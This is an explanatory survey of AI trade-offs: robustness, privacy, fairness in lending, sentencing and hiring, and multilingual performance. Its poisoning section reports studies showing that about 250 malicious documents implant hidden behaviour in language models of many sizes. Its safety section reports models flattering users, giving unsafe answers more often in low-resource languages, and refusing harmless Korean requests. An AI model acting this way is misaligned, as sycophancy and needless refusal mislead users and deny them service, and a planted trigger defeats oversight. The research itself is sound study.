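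Later work continues to improve the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but slowly. *Generalist++* (2025) describes a training method that, for one common design, raised standard accuracy on ImageNet from 64.0% to 65.5% and robust accuracy by 0.9 points. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) tested 36 vision models and found that a tenfold increase in data cut the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, while a tenfold increase in model size cut it by 13.4%. The quality of the data also matters, since some models trained on carefully selected pictures beat others trained on far more.

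Whether robustness is worth the loss in accuracy depends partly on how common attacks are. On average, the robust ImageNet models classified 73.1% of normal pictures and 46.7% of attacked pictures correctly. If an ordinary model gets 81.6% of normal pictures right and every attacked picture wrong, the robust model gets more right overall only when attackers have altered more than about 15% of the pictures. Few systems face so many attacks, but a single successful attack may do much more harm than an ordinary mistake. These figures apply only to image classifiers. Someone attacking a chatbot can rewrite the whole message, so a limit on pixel changes has no obvious equivalent there.

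### Fake users and the "impossible safety" argument

Attackers can also tamper with the data a model learns from, which is called poisoning. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) argues that a large model cannot be both highly accurate and secure, because developers train it on text from huge numbers of users, some of them fake. At each training step, software computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust every parameter. The overall gradient is an average of the gradients from individual users' data. A method that secured training in general would therefore also have to secure a simple average, and the paper proves that no method can do this perfectly.

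Their proof compares two situations that produce identical data. Suppose 1,000 users each submit a number between −1 and 1, and 999 submit −1 while one submits +1. If the user who submitted +1 is fake, the average of the honest users' numbers is −1. If that user is honest but unusual, and one of the others is fake, the honest average is −997/999, or about −0.998. Software that has only the numbers must give the same answer in both situations, so in at least one of them it is wrong by at least 0.001. In general, if f of N users are fake and each user submits a list of numbers (a vector) with length at most Δ, no method can guarantee an error below fΔ/(N − f).

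El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with one malicious user in 1,000 and a model with 10¹² parameters, and conclude that the squared error cannot be made smaller than 10⁶. That number is large because it adds up the errors in a trillion parameters. They assume that the squared length of a user's vector also grows with the number of parameters, so it is about 10¹² here. Their theorem puts the squared error at half a millionth of that, and a sharper version in a footnote puts it at about one millionth. The error itself is therefore about 0.1% of a vector's length whatever the size of the model, just as in the example with single numbers.

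The bound matters more when there are many attackers. If 10% of users are fake, the unavoidable error is 11% of Δ, and if a third are fake, it is 50%. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider one fake user in 1,000 a very optimistic assumption, and note that Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. Even a few attackers could matter if honest users disagree so much that their vectors nearly cancel out. If the honest average is only 0.001Δ long, an error of 0.001Δ could erase it. The argument depends on honest users disagreeing, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that training can be made secure when most users are honest and have similar data.

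The theorem therefore rules out perfect protection, but it does not show that protection must greatly reduce accuracy. A more practical conflict is that a developer who used only text from trusted sources would have to give up most of the available data. By one estimate, English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, while a billion people typing a page a day would produce 10¹⁵ words in a decade.

### Whether averaging describes modern training

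Averaging fairly describes one training step, but users do not have equal influence on the model. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), for example, reports that the developers filtered the training text and gave some sources more weight, so a single document could appear up to seven times.

The harm an attack does to the finished model also doesn't reliably average out as the amount of clean text grows. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 malicious documents compromised all of them to a similar degree, even though the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This is probably because the planted behaviour appears only in rare circumstances that clean text hardly covers, so there is little to dilute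 it.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) instead studies general damage, measured by how much worse a model becomes at predicting ordinary text. It proves that, under the usual smoothness assumptions, damage should grow with the square of the corrupted share of the data. In its experiments, damage grew as a fractional power of that share, and the power varied with model size and training time. In one version of a simplified model that the paper solves exactly, the power is 1 when data are plentiful and 1/2 when they are not. Cutting the corrupted share a hundredfold would then reduce the damage a hundredfold in the first case and tenfold in the second, compared with ten-thousandfold under the square law.

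These experiments are a better reason to worry about poisoning than the figure of 10⁶. They show that attacks require few resources, but they don't show that a secure model must be inaccurate.

### What privacy costs

Large models can memorise private text and repeat it. Differential privacy limits this by requiring the trained model to be nearly the same whether or not any one person's data were included. Including that person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a tiny allowance δ. With ε = 2, the factor is about 7.4. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

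El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a theorem that the squared error of a private average is at least proportional to dΔ²/N², where d is the number of parameters, ignoring logarithms and a factor for the strictness of the privacy. They conclude that N must be much larger than d, which is impossible for a model with a trillion parameters. Here they again measure error in absolute terms. Relative to Δ², the bound is d/N², so N only has to be much larger than the square root of d. For a trillion parameters, that square root is a million, and with a billion users the bound is about one part in a million.

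Actual private models lose much more accuracy than this calculation suggests. Google trained VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start. The training software limits how much each piece of text can change the model and then adds random noise. The paper *VaultGemma* compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size, and GPT-2, a non-private model from 2019. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares the factual accuracy of the same three models' output.

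| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Trivia questions | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Factual accuracy on science topics | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Training for privacy thus left the model roughly five years behind, although part of its gap with Gemma 3 comes from Gemma 3's newer training recipe. But Google's team could not detect any memorised text in VaultGemma, though it found some in every non-private Gemma model.

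The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), not each person. If someone's secret appears in five sequences, the factor rises, by a simple calculation, from e² (about 7.4) to e¹⁰ (about 22,000). El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that a person's secrets may be in other people's data, as when parents discuss a child by email.

A less demanding option is to make only the final stage of training private, though this leaves everything the model learned earlier unprotected. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that even this partial protection lowered the accuracy of Gemma-2-2B on a news-sorting task from 92.6% to 87.1% at ε = 3. Loosening the privacy limit to ε = 8 recovered only 0.3 points, so most of the loss came from making the training private at all.

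### Why protection can cost some groups more

Adding noise to data to protect individuals' privacy can distort results for small groups much more than for large ones. Suppose a hospital protects its patients by shifting every count it publishes up or down by about 10. This changes the apparent rate of a disease by about one percentage point in a group of 1,000 patients, but by about 20 points in a group of 50. Private training may have a similar effect on what a model learns about minorities. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) say in *Position* that it often does, but they do not measure the effect by group size.

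Adversarial training could also affect groups unequally, because it teaches a model to ignore faint clues. If the remaining clues work best for one group, perhaps because a warning sign is easier to see on pale skin, accuracy falls more for everyone else.

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) tested adversarial training on models that used 45,222 American records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The models did not use a person's sex as an input. The table gives results for the simpler of the two models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else. The gap is the share of men the model predicted to be high earners minus the same share for women, in percentage points.

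| Training | Balanced accuracy, no attack | Balanced accuracy, attack | Gap, no attack | Gap, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5% | 64.1% | 19.0 | 23.9 |
| Adversarial | 74.0% | 71.9% | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Adversarial, with a limit on the gap | 69.1% | 67.3% | 9.1 | 9.2 |

Adversarial training stopped the attack from widening the gap much, but left the original gap almost unchanged. Limiting the gap halved it and lowered balanced accuracy by almost five points.

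The results differ on another measure of fairness, which counts only people who were actually high earners. With no attack, the ordinary model recognised high-earning men 12.2 points more often than high-earning women. Adversarial training raised the difference to 17.3 points, and the limit on the gap reversed it, so that the model recognised women 3.0 points more often. Results varied by four or five points between the three runs, so this small reversal may be due to chance, but the second model showed a larger one, from 8.7 points in men's favour to 8.7 in women's. Rivas and Frank also cite earlier work on the same data in which adversarial training increased unfairness. These results show that making a model robust does not make it fair and may make it less fair.

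### Whether causal models can soften the conflicts

Binkyte and colleagues argue that these conflicts have a common source. Fairness requires a model's answers to stay the same when a person's group changes, privacy when one person's data is added or removed, and robustness when people use the model in a different setting. But training for accuracy rewards a model for using every correlation it can find. Developers often suppress all the correlations at once and lose useful ones along with the harmful ones. If they knew which factors cause which, they could remove only the harmful ones.

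Their example is a simulated hospital that predicts which patients will be readmitted within 30 days. Age affects laboratory results, which are a legitimate reason to expect readmission. It also affects a patient's type of insurance, which the team treats as an unfair stand-in for age. Each hospital's equipment also leaves traces in the data that help prediction only at that hospital. A model given this structure can use the laboratory results and ignore the insurance type and the equipment traces.

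In the simulation, this model did best on fairness, privacy and ease of explanation, but a model with only partial causal knowledge did better at a hospital outside its training data. Adding noise to all the data reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still infer patients' insurance. But the noise also made the predictions depend less on insurance, so privacy noise can improve one kind of fairness even if it harms small groups in other ways.

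Binkyte and colleagues present this as an argument with an illustration. They designed the simulated data to show the conflicts clearly and gave the best model the correct causal structure. Real developers rarely know that structure, and an incorrect one can make a model ignore things it should use. In large language models, many concepts share the same internal representations, so it is hard to remove one without disturbing others. Binkyte and colleagues also accept that some conflicts will remain, including between strong privacy and usefulness.

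Causal knowledge is probably more useful against changes of setting than against deliberate attacks. The dose of a drug may cause readmission, in which case a causal model should use it, but anyone who can edit the patient's record can falsify the dose.

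## Whether fairness conflicts with accuracy

In the income data, limiting the gap between men and women made the model less accurate. How much accuracy a model loses to fairness depends on what people want to make equal. Some kinds of equality also can't be achieved together, which is a separate problem from the loss of accuracy.

The best-known dispute about whether fairness conflicts with accuracy concerns COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of Black and white people with that rating went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair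 prediction with disparate impact*, examined the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' figures were correct.

### Two kinds of equality that exclude each other

Suppose a tool flags people in two groups of 1,000 people each. Half of group A and a fifth of group B are true cases, meaning they have the outcome the tool is meant to predict. In both groups, the tool flags 80% of the true cases, and 80% of the people it flags are true cases.

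| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| True cases the tool flags | 400 | 160 |
| False alarms | 100 | 40 |
| People who are not cases | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The false positive rate is the share of people who are not cases but whom the tool flags anyway. It is four times as high in group A, and no redesign can change this while the other figures stay the same. Chouldechova gives the general formula:

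false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV is the share of flagged people who are true cases, and FNR is the share of true cases the tool misses. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, only p/(1 − p) differs. It is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B.

In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. By the formula, if PPV and miss rates were equal for both groups, the false positive rate would be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual difference was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders. The base rates are open to question because "reoffending" here means a new arrest. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the tool will also learn that difference in arrests.

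A developer could equalise the false positive rates instead. Raising group B's rate to 20% would produce 160 false alarms alongside the 160 true cases, so a flag would be right 80% of the time in group A and 50% of the time in group B. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same rating differently depending on their group.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. It considers three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for true cases in both groups, and the same average score for everyone else in both groups. All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate.

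To prove this, let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of people who are not cases, and y the average score of true cases. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of true cases, so p = (1 − p)x + py, which gives x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). If two groups have different base rates, the same x and y can satisfy this equation for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction. This limit applies to human judges too. When the base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, but such a tool would be useless.

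### Approximate equality

Few people need the rates to match exactly across groups. Suppose the base rates are 50% in one group and 40% in another, the tool misses 20% of true cases in each, and 80% of the cases it flags in the first group and 75% in the second are true cases. The false positive rates are then 20% and 17.8%, so the groups differ by at most five percentage points on all three measures.

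Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, looked for such near-equality in five real data sets, including Ukrainian exam results, Taiwanese loans and American census surveys. For each combination of prediction task and way of grouping people, they searched for a set of people to flag that kept all three measures close without lowering PPV. They found one for at least some list lengths in 29 of the 32 combinations. In one of the failures, a task about a German exam, the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. The search succeeded in a task about travel times, where the difference in base rates was slightly larger but the rates were nearer 50%.

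This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a working model would be, because the search used the true outcomes, which nobody knows when making a decision. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding a model that can identify these people is a further problem.

They also found that near-equality gets easier to achieve as predictions improve. In the example with base rates of 50% and 20%, raising PPV from 80% to 95% cuts the false positive rates to 4.2% and 1.1%, and the difference between them from 15 points to about three. However, people in group A are still four times as likely to suffer a false alarm, so the ratio between the rates has not improved.

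### What equal error rates cost

In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) compares error rates by dividing one by another and proves that equality can conflict with accuracy even when only one measure of fairness is used.

Suppose the lowest achievable error rate is 2% for a group of 900 people and 10% for another group of 100, because the available information reveals less about the smaller group. The lowest possible total is 18 + 10 = 28 errors, or 2.8%. If the two rates must be equal, the developer has to raise the larger group's rate to at least 10%, since the smaller group's rate can't go any lower. The total is then at least 100 errors.

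In general, if everyone else's error rate is ε times the harder group's, with ε no greater than 1, the overall error is at least ε times the harder group's unavoidable error. Strict equality means ε = 1, which gives the 10%. If a looser rule let everyone else have half the harder group's error rate, the overall error would still be at least 5% (5.5% in this example).

Strict equality here adds 72 errors without helping anyone in the smaller group. A rule that requires only equality can be met by harming the better-off group, which in medicine would mean deliberately misdiagnosing people. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection.

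Defenders of equal error rates can reply that the rule gives developers a reason to improve the system for the group it serves worst, especially if they can't release it until the rates match. That is a good argument for making equal rates a target during development, but not for adding errors to a finished system. A maximum error rate for every group would create much the same incentive without adding errors. With a limit of 5%, the developer could leave the larger group's error rate unchanged, but would have to find better information about the smaller group or not use the system on it.

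### More data and better models

Errors that are unavoidable with the information available may be avoidable with more. If a new blood test lowered the smaller group's best error rate from 10% to 3%, the lowest overall error would fall from 2.8% to 2.1%. Requiring equal error rates would then add 0.9 percentage points to the overall error, compared with 7.2 before. Than proves that a model too simple to capture one group's patterns creates the same conflict, and a more flexible model can then lower the minimum error. Both remedies help the worse-off group without making anyone else worse off.

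Small samples are another source of inequality, even when the data contain no mistakes and a perfect rule exists. Suppose a developer estimates how common a condition is from 900 people in one group and 100 in another. If the true rate is 50% in both, the typical error is 1.7 percentage points for the larger group and 5 points for the smaller. With a hundred times as much data, the errors shrink to 0.17 and 0.5 points. Collecting data only from the smaller group would close the gap with less additional data.

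Than's theorem on samples is weaker than this intuition. It concerns the larger group's error divided by the smaller group's, with a minimum set on the denominator to keep it away from zero. For any training method, there is some population in which this ratio is at least 1/4 on average. This shows that no method can make errors almost disappear in every conceivable population. It doesn't show that the errors will be unequal, because a ratio of 1 means equality. Than accepts that the size of these effects in real applications is still unknown.

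### Four public programmes

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured how much making models fairer reduced their accuracy in four programmes with too few resources to help everyone. They worked with the government bodies responsible for three of the programmes and used public data for the fourth.

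| Programme | What the model selects | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people for mental health outreach, to keep them out of jail | White and non-white people |
| San José, California | Apartment buildings for safety inspections | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| El Salvador | 10,000 students at risk of dropping out | Students too old for their grade, and others |
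| DonorsChoose, a US charity | 1,000 classroom funding requests likely to fail | Poorer and richer schools |

They measured accuracy as the share of selected cases that needed help, and fairness as recall, the share of all cases in need that the programme selects. They argue that recall suits programmes that offer help, because overlooking someone in need is the worst error such a programme can make. For bail decisions, false alarms would matter more.

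Without correction, the models' recall in Kansas was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity in El Salvador was as large as 250%. The team then gave each group its own cut-off score, chosen so that recall was equal across groups and the total number selected stayed the same. They set the cut-offs on past data and tested them on later cases.

The correction greatly reduced the disparities, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every programme. None of these changes was statistically significant (p-values from 0.47 to 0.84). High p-values alone don't prove that accuracy stayed the same, but a loss of less than a point matters little when the models were two to four times as accurate as random selection.

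These results don't contradict the impossibility theorems. Rodolfa and colleagues equalised only recall, whereas Chouldechova's result concerns several measures at once. Than's theorem doesn't apply either, because no group has an unavoidable rate of misses. A programme with unlimited money could help everyone. People miss out because places are scarce, and a programme can move places from one group to another. Each move takes a place from one person in need and gives it to another, so it redistributes help rather than levelling down.

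The swaps lose little accuracy because people just above and just below a cut-off have similar scores. Suppose the last 20 people on a list of 500 each have a 50% chance of going back to jail, and the next 20 below the line each have a 48% chance. Swapping the two groups loses 0.4 correct choices on average, less than 0.1% of the list. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses of accuracy where a programme can help many more people, or where the data are much less predictive for one group.

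The researchers also tried a more elaborate method, picking the best model separately for each group, but it was less effective at equalising recall for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the Kansas data. With so few cases, a model can score well by luck. When the researchers resampled the data to raise the Hispanic share above 20%, this method did as well as the simpler one.

### Different cut-offs for different groups

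Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, study yes-or-no decisions such as whether to grant a loan. They prove that, for a wide range of fairness measures, every rule on the Pareto frontier between the decision-maker's goals and fairness uses a separate cut-off for each group. The frontier's position depends on the population and on what the parties value, but not on the algorithm, so a court could estimate how far a company's system falls short of the best available compromise without examining how the company built it. The theorem covers only one fairness measure at a time, and using it requires good estimates of each group's probabilities.

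Some rules on the frontier are perverse. One of the simulations could describe a treatment that saves sick patients but seriously harms healthy ones. Fairness is defined as a small difference in average benefit between two groups. At first, the best way to shrink the difference is to treat more of the better-off group, and eventually all of it, including people whom the treatment will probably harm. To shrink it further, the best rule withholds treatment from those in that group who are *most* likely to be sick. This is an extreme form of levelling down, and an optimiser will find it if the score rewards it. A score that counts only the benefit to the worse-off group would not reward this.

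Wilms and Heitz also tested a published training method on the income data. The method had no access to the protected characteristic, but it still applied different cut-offs to the two groups, because a model can often infer group membership from other details. This is awkward for any law that forbids different cut-offs but allows models without access to the characteristic, since the two kinds of model may make nearly the same decisions.

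Regulators give little guidance on which compromise to choose. In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) imagine a court comparing three risk tools. The first is accurate but overstates the risk for Black and male defendants. The second makes slightly more errors but spreads them evenly. The third is accurate and spreads its errors evenly, but needs more sensitive personal data. They find that official frameworks list accuracy, equality and privacy as goals without ranking them, so critics can fault any of the three tools. They propose that the law accept a tool as fair enough if its developer weighed the options deliberately. This would protect careful developers, but it would also leave a decision about other people's rights largely to them.

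Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 Americans about automated decisions on insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. The compromises respondents accepted between fairness, accuracy, privacy and security varied with the setting, and many regarded an unfair result as inaccurate.

### Language models that read job applications

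Employers increasingly use language models to screen applicants, and researchers test these models by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. A model can treat both applications equally without losing accuracy unless the name carries information about how well someone will do the job, and none of the theorems above justifies treating them differently.

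Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real American jobs. GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose applicants with typically white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. This gap was slightly larger than the 1.6 points found in an earlier experiment with human recruiters at 108 large companies. The 13 newer models either showed no clear difference or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. Most of them also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex, so equal treatment is achievable, at least in this test. The models had to answer in one word, without reasoning first, which may not be how employers use them.

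In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations, stating each candidate's characteristics openly. Models with the usual final training in following instructions and human norms selected women 13% more often than equally qualified men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. In past experiments, human employers gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses. The models therefore seem much less biased against disabled people, although the experiments differed in design.

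To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after their final training. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold, and the penalty for disabled candidates more than doubled. But before this training, the models hardly responded to qualifications either, and the weight they gave to qualifications grew three- to fivefold. Much of the apparent increase in bias may therefore come from models starting to respond to the application at all. Relative to qualifications, disability counted for less after training than before. In the one model family with public training data, the safety examples contained fewer arguments for the equal standing of disabled people than of women or racial minorities, which might explain why only disabled candidates were penalized.

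Averages by race or sex alone can hide how models treat people of a particular race and sex. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment by An and colleagues with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. Bias also depends on the wording of the job advertisement. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), most models gave non-white candidates higher scores when the advertisement used inclusive language, by up to 2.03 points for Gemma 3. When the advertisement used language about cultural fit, Mistral scored non-white candidates 1.27 points lower than white candidates.

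One audit with one prompt therefore reveals little about how a model will treat applicants elsewhere. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) adds that researchers rarely check whether their test could detect bias, so a finding of no bias is hard to interpret. They could check by including a model with a known bias, such as GPT-3.5. Employers have growing reason to care about these details. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software many of the largest American companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination by race, sex and age.

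## Whether one system can serve all languages and cultures well

Current models work far better in some languages than in others, so a hiring model that treats men and women equally in English may still misread an application written in Hausa. Researchers disagree about whether models are also less safe in the languages they handle worst. One group of researchers claims that no affordable system can represent everyone's values.

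### Where the gaps come from

Models learn languages mainly from web text, and most languages have very little of it. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) uses each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a rough guide to how much text in that language models were trained on. English has 41% of the pages, German 6% and Fijian 0.0001%. Even Tagalog, with about 80 million speakers, has only 0.01%, because much of the Philippine web is in English.

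Rarer languages also cost more to process. A tokenizer, the software that splits text into units called tokens, typically keeps common English words whole but breaks words in other languages into many pieces. Companies charge by the token and limit how many tokens a model can read at once, so a patient who writes in Khmer may pay more and fit less of a medical history into the conversation. With Google's tokenizer, Khmer takes 2.2 times as many tokens per character as English. With the least efficient tokenizers, the same Khmer text can cost about six times as much as with Google's. Comparing languages by character is less exact than comparing tokenizers on the same text, because one Chinese character carries more meaning than one Latin letter.

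Developers often measure a model's command of other languages with translated English tests, which can hide these gaps. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, ranked three open models, each with and without extended reasoning, on a translated mathematics competition. The ranking nearly matched the one on a similar English competition (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means identical) but had almost no relation to how people rated the models' answers on a public voting site (−0.09). This suggests that the translated test mainly measured mathematical reasoning. Six results are very few for a correlation, but one model's errors support the same conclusion, since all its failures on questions in French, Russian and Thai came from faulty reasoning rather than misreading the question. Multiple-choice questions from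 local sources had a similar weakness because they mostly tested knowledge of facts.

Human judgment is scarce too. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model learns to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, say that developers typically collect 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, mostly from Western, well-educated raters, though they assert this rather than measure it. Safety work is also concentrated in a few languages. Developers rarely do safety training outside English, and most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to an industry brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations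 for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026).

### How much meaning survives translation

Burkert and colleagues had each model translate 100 English sentences into 29 languages and then, in a separate request, back into English. Three AI judges compared the two English versions and scored how much of the meaning remained, from 1 (almost none) to 5 (all of it). This way, the judges didn't have to read languages such as Fijian or Quechua, which AI models read poorly. On 300 sample translations, the AI judges' average scores agreed fairly well with those of three professional linguists (a correlation of 0.78).

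The team tested 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026 and reported results for the 50 hardest sentences, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The earliest models averaged 0.33 on the ten least-resourced languages and 0.82 on well-resourced languages, while the latest averaged 0.51 and 0.85. The gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.34, partly because the well-resourced languages had little room to improve. The comparison does not follow any one model over time.

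A score of 0.51 is about 3 on the judges' original scale, which means the core of the message survives but something important is missing. The best recent models score about 0.74 in the low-resource group, or nearly 4, the level at which only minor details are lost. The missing part is often who did what, so "she dismissed his concerns" may come back as "the concerns were dismissed". An error like this could be dangerous in a message about which of two relatives took which medicine.

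Averaged over all models, German scored 0.88 and Fijian 0.29. Scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of web pages, so each tenfold increase in that share went with a roughly constant gain. Maltese scored about 0.74 despite having only 0.003% of the pages, perhaps because it is an official EU language and translators have produced many texts that match versions in other languages. This suggests that good data can make up for a small web presence if someone pays to produce it.

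Round-trip translation, into another language and back, is an indirect test. The same model translates in both directions, so two mistakes can cancel out, and a low score doesn't show which direction failed. Skorobogat and colleagues built a harder version that sends 200 texts through chains of several languages before returning to English. A score of 80 is the usual threshold for a usable translation. Open models scored above 88 on chains of well-resourced languages and below 50 on chains of low-resource ones. Errors accumulate along a chain, so it is hard to judge any single language from these scores. The test's scores closely matched user ratings (0.94), but that comparison covered only seven languages, all well-resourced.

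Fluent output can also hide a weak grasp of a language. For M-GATE's grammar test, linguists wrote sentences intended to trick models, half of which contained an error. The two best models judged only about 68% correctly, and most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Models do much better on ordinary errors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.36 on the trick sentences and 0.94 on ordinary ones. Models tended to accept faulty sentences, so a health ministry should not rely on a model alone to check its translated leaflets.

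### Whether models are less safe in some languages

Early tests found that models gave harmful answers more often in low-resource languages than in English. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated one of these tests on 13 newer models and collected 81,900 answers in ten languages. It compared the share of unsafe answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese with the share in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. The table gives the difference in percentage points for nine of the models. A positive number means a higher share of unsafe answers in the low-resource languages.

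| Model | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5-7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | +2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | −0.3 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | −0.5 |

The gap in unsafe answer rates between high-resource and low-resource languages was within one percentage point for all four OpenAI and Anthropic models. Lee and colleagues say the same of Google's models, but they report a gap of 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro. Unsafe answers can be common even where the gap is small. Across all 13 models, 22.2% of answers in the high-resource languages and 24.5% in the low-resource ones were unsafe.

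The team's main experiment, in English and Korean, found a similar difference between closed and open models. When researchers made harmful requests in plain words, five closed models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, while five open models complied 6.0 points more often. But some models also refused harmless requests up to about twice as often in Korean, so a system can look safer in a language partly because it is less useful there.

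Three other studies from 2026 found large gaps. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. For each of 4,950 prompts in 38 languages, it compared the probabilities each model assigned to two ready-made replies, one agreeing with the user and one disagreeing or refusing. The models gave the agreeing reply the higher probability 11.1 to 36.4 points more often in the five least-covered languages, which include Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in 19 well-covered ones. The gap was no smaller on dangerous topics. For Qwen 2.5, it was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 on safety-critical ones.

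Two of the six models, Gemma 3 12B and Sarvam-M, had almost no gap in sycophancy between well-covered languages and the 14 languages in the middle group. Their developers had trained them for particular language families, so targeted training seems to help. Sycophancy was also higher where tokenizers split words into more pieces. The splitting may not cause the sycophancy, since languages with little training text tend to have both. The sycophancy measure also averages probabilities over tokens, so splitting could distort the measured score as well as affect the model's behaviour.

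Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, examined the internal states of small open models instead of their answers. They subtracted a model's average internal state on harmless English requests from its average on harmful ones, which gives a list of numbers, r. The same calculation in Twi gives another list, s. The share of the English difference that survives in Twi is (r · s)/(r · r), which is 100% if the lists are identical and 0% if they are unrelated. Across three models and four African languages, the share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. A model might still refuse requests in Twi through some other internal process, which this measure would miss.

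*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as safety judges, which read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and decide whether the chatbot broke a written policy. The policies and conversations were based on questions from experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers and lawyers. DeepSeek-3.1, the largest model, had an F1 score of 98.4 in English and 80.6 when both the policy and the conversation were in one of ten African languages. F1 penalises both missed violations and false alarms. Google Translate produced the African-language versions, and native speakers checked only 20 examples in each of four languages, so translation errors may explain part of the drop.

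### Why the safety results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from testing different models. Llama 3.1-8B did badly in all three studies that included it. In low-resource languages, it gave unsafe answers 17.4 points more often, preferred the agreeable reply 11.1 points more often, and scored 26.5 points lower as a safety judge. None of the studies that found large gaps tested the leading closed models, so their results don't contradict the small gaps found for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

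The choice of model can't explain everything. DeepSeek V3.2 had no gap in the test of harmful requests, while the closely related DeepSeek-3.1 lost 18 points as a judge in African languages. The tasks probably matter too, because a model can refuse an obviously harmful request after understanding it only roughly, but it must read closely to check a conversation against five to eight rules. A model may also give a harmless answer because it has misunderstood the question. Lee and colleagues cite other research that found some models less safe in English than in rarer languages and attributed part of the difference to weaker models' limited ability in those languages.

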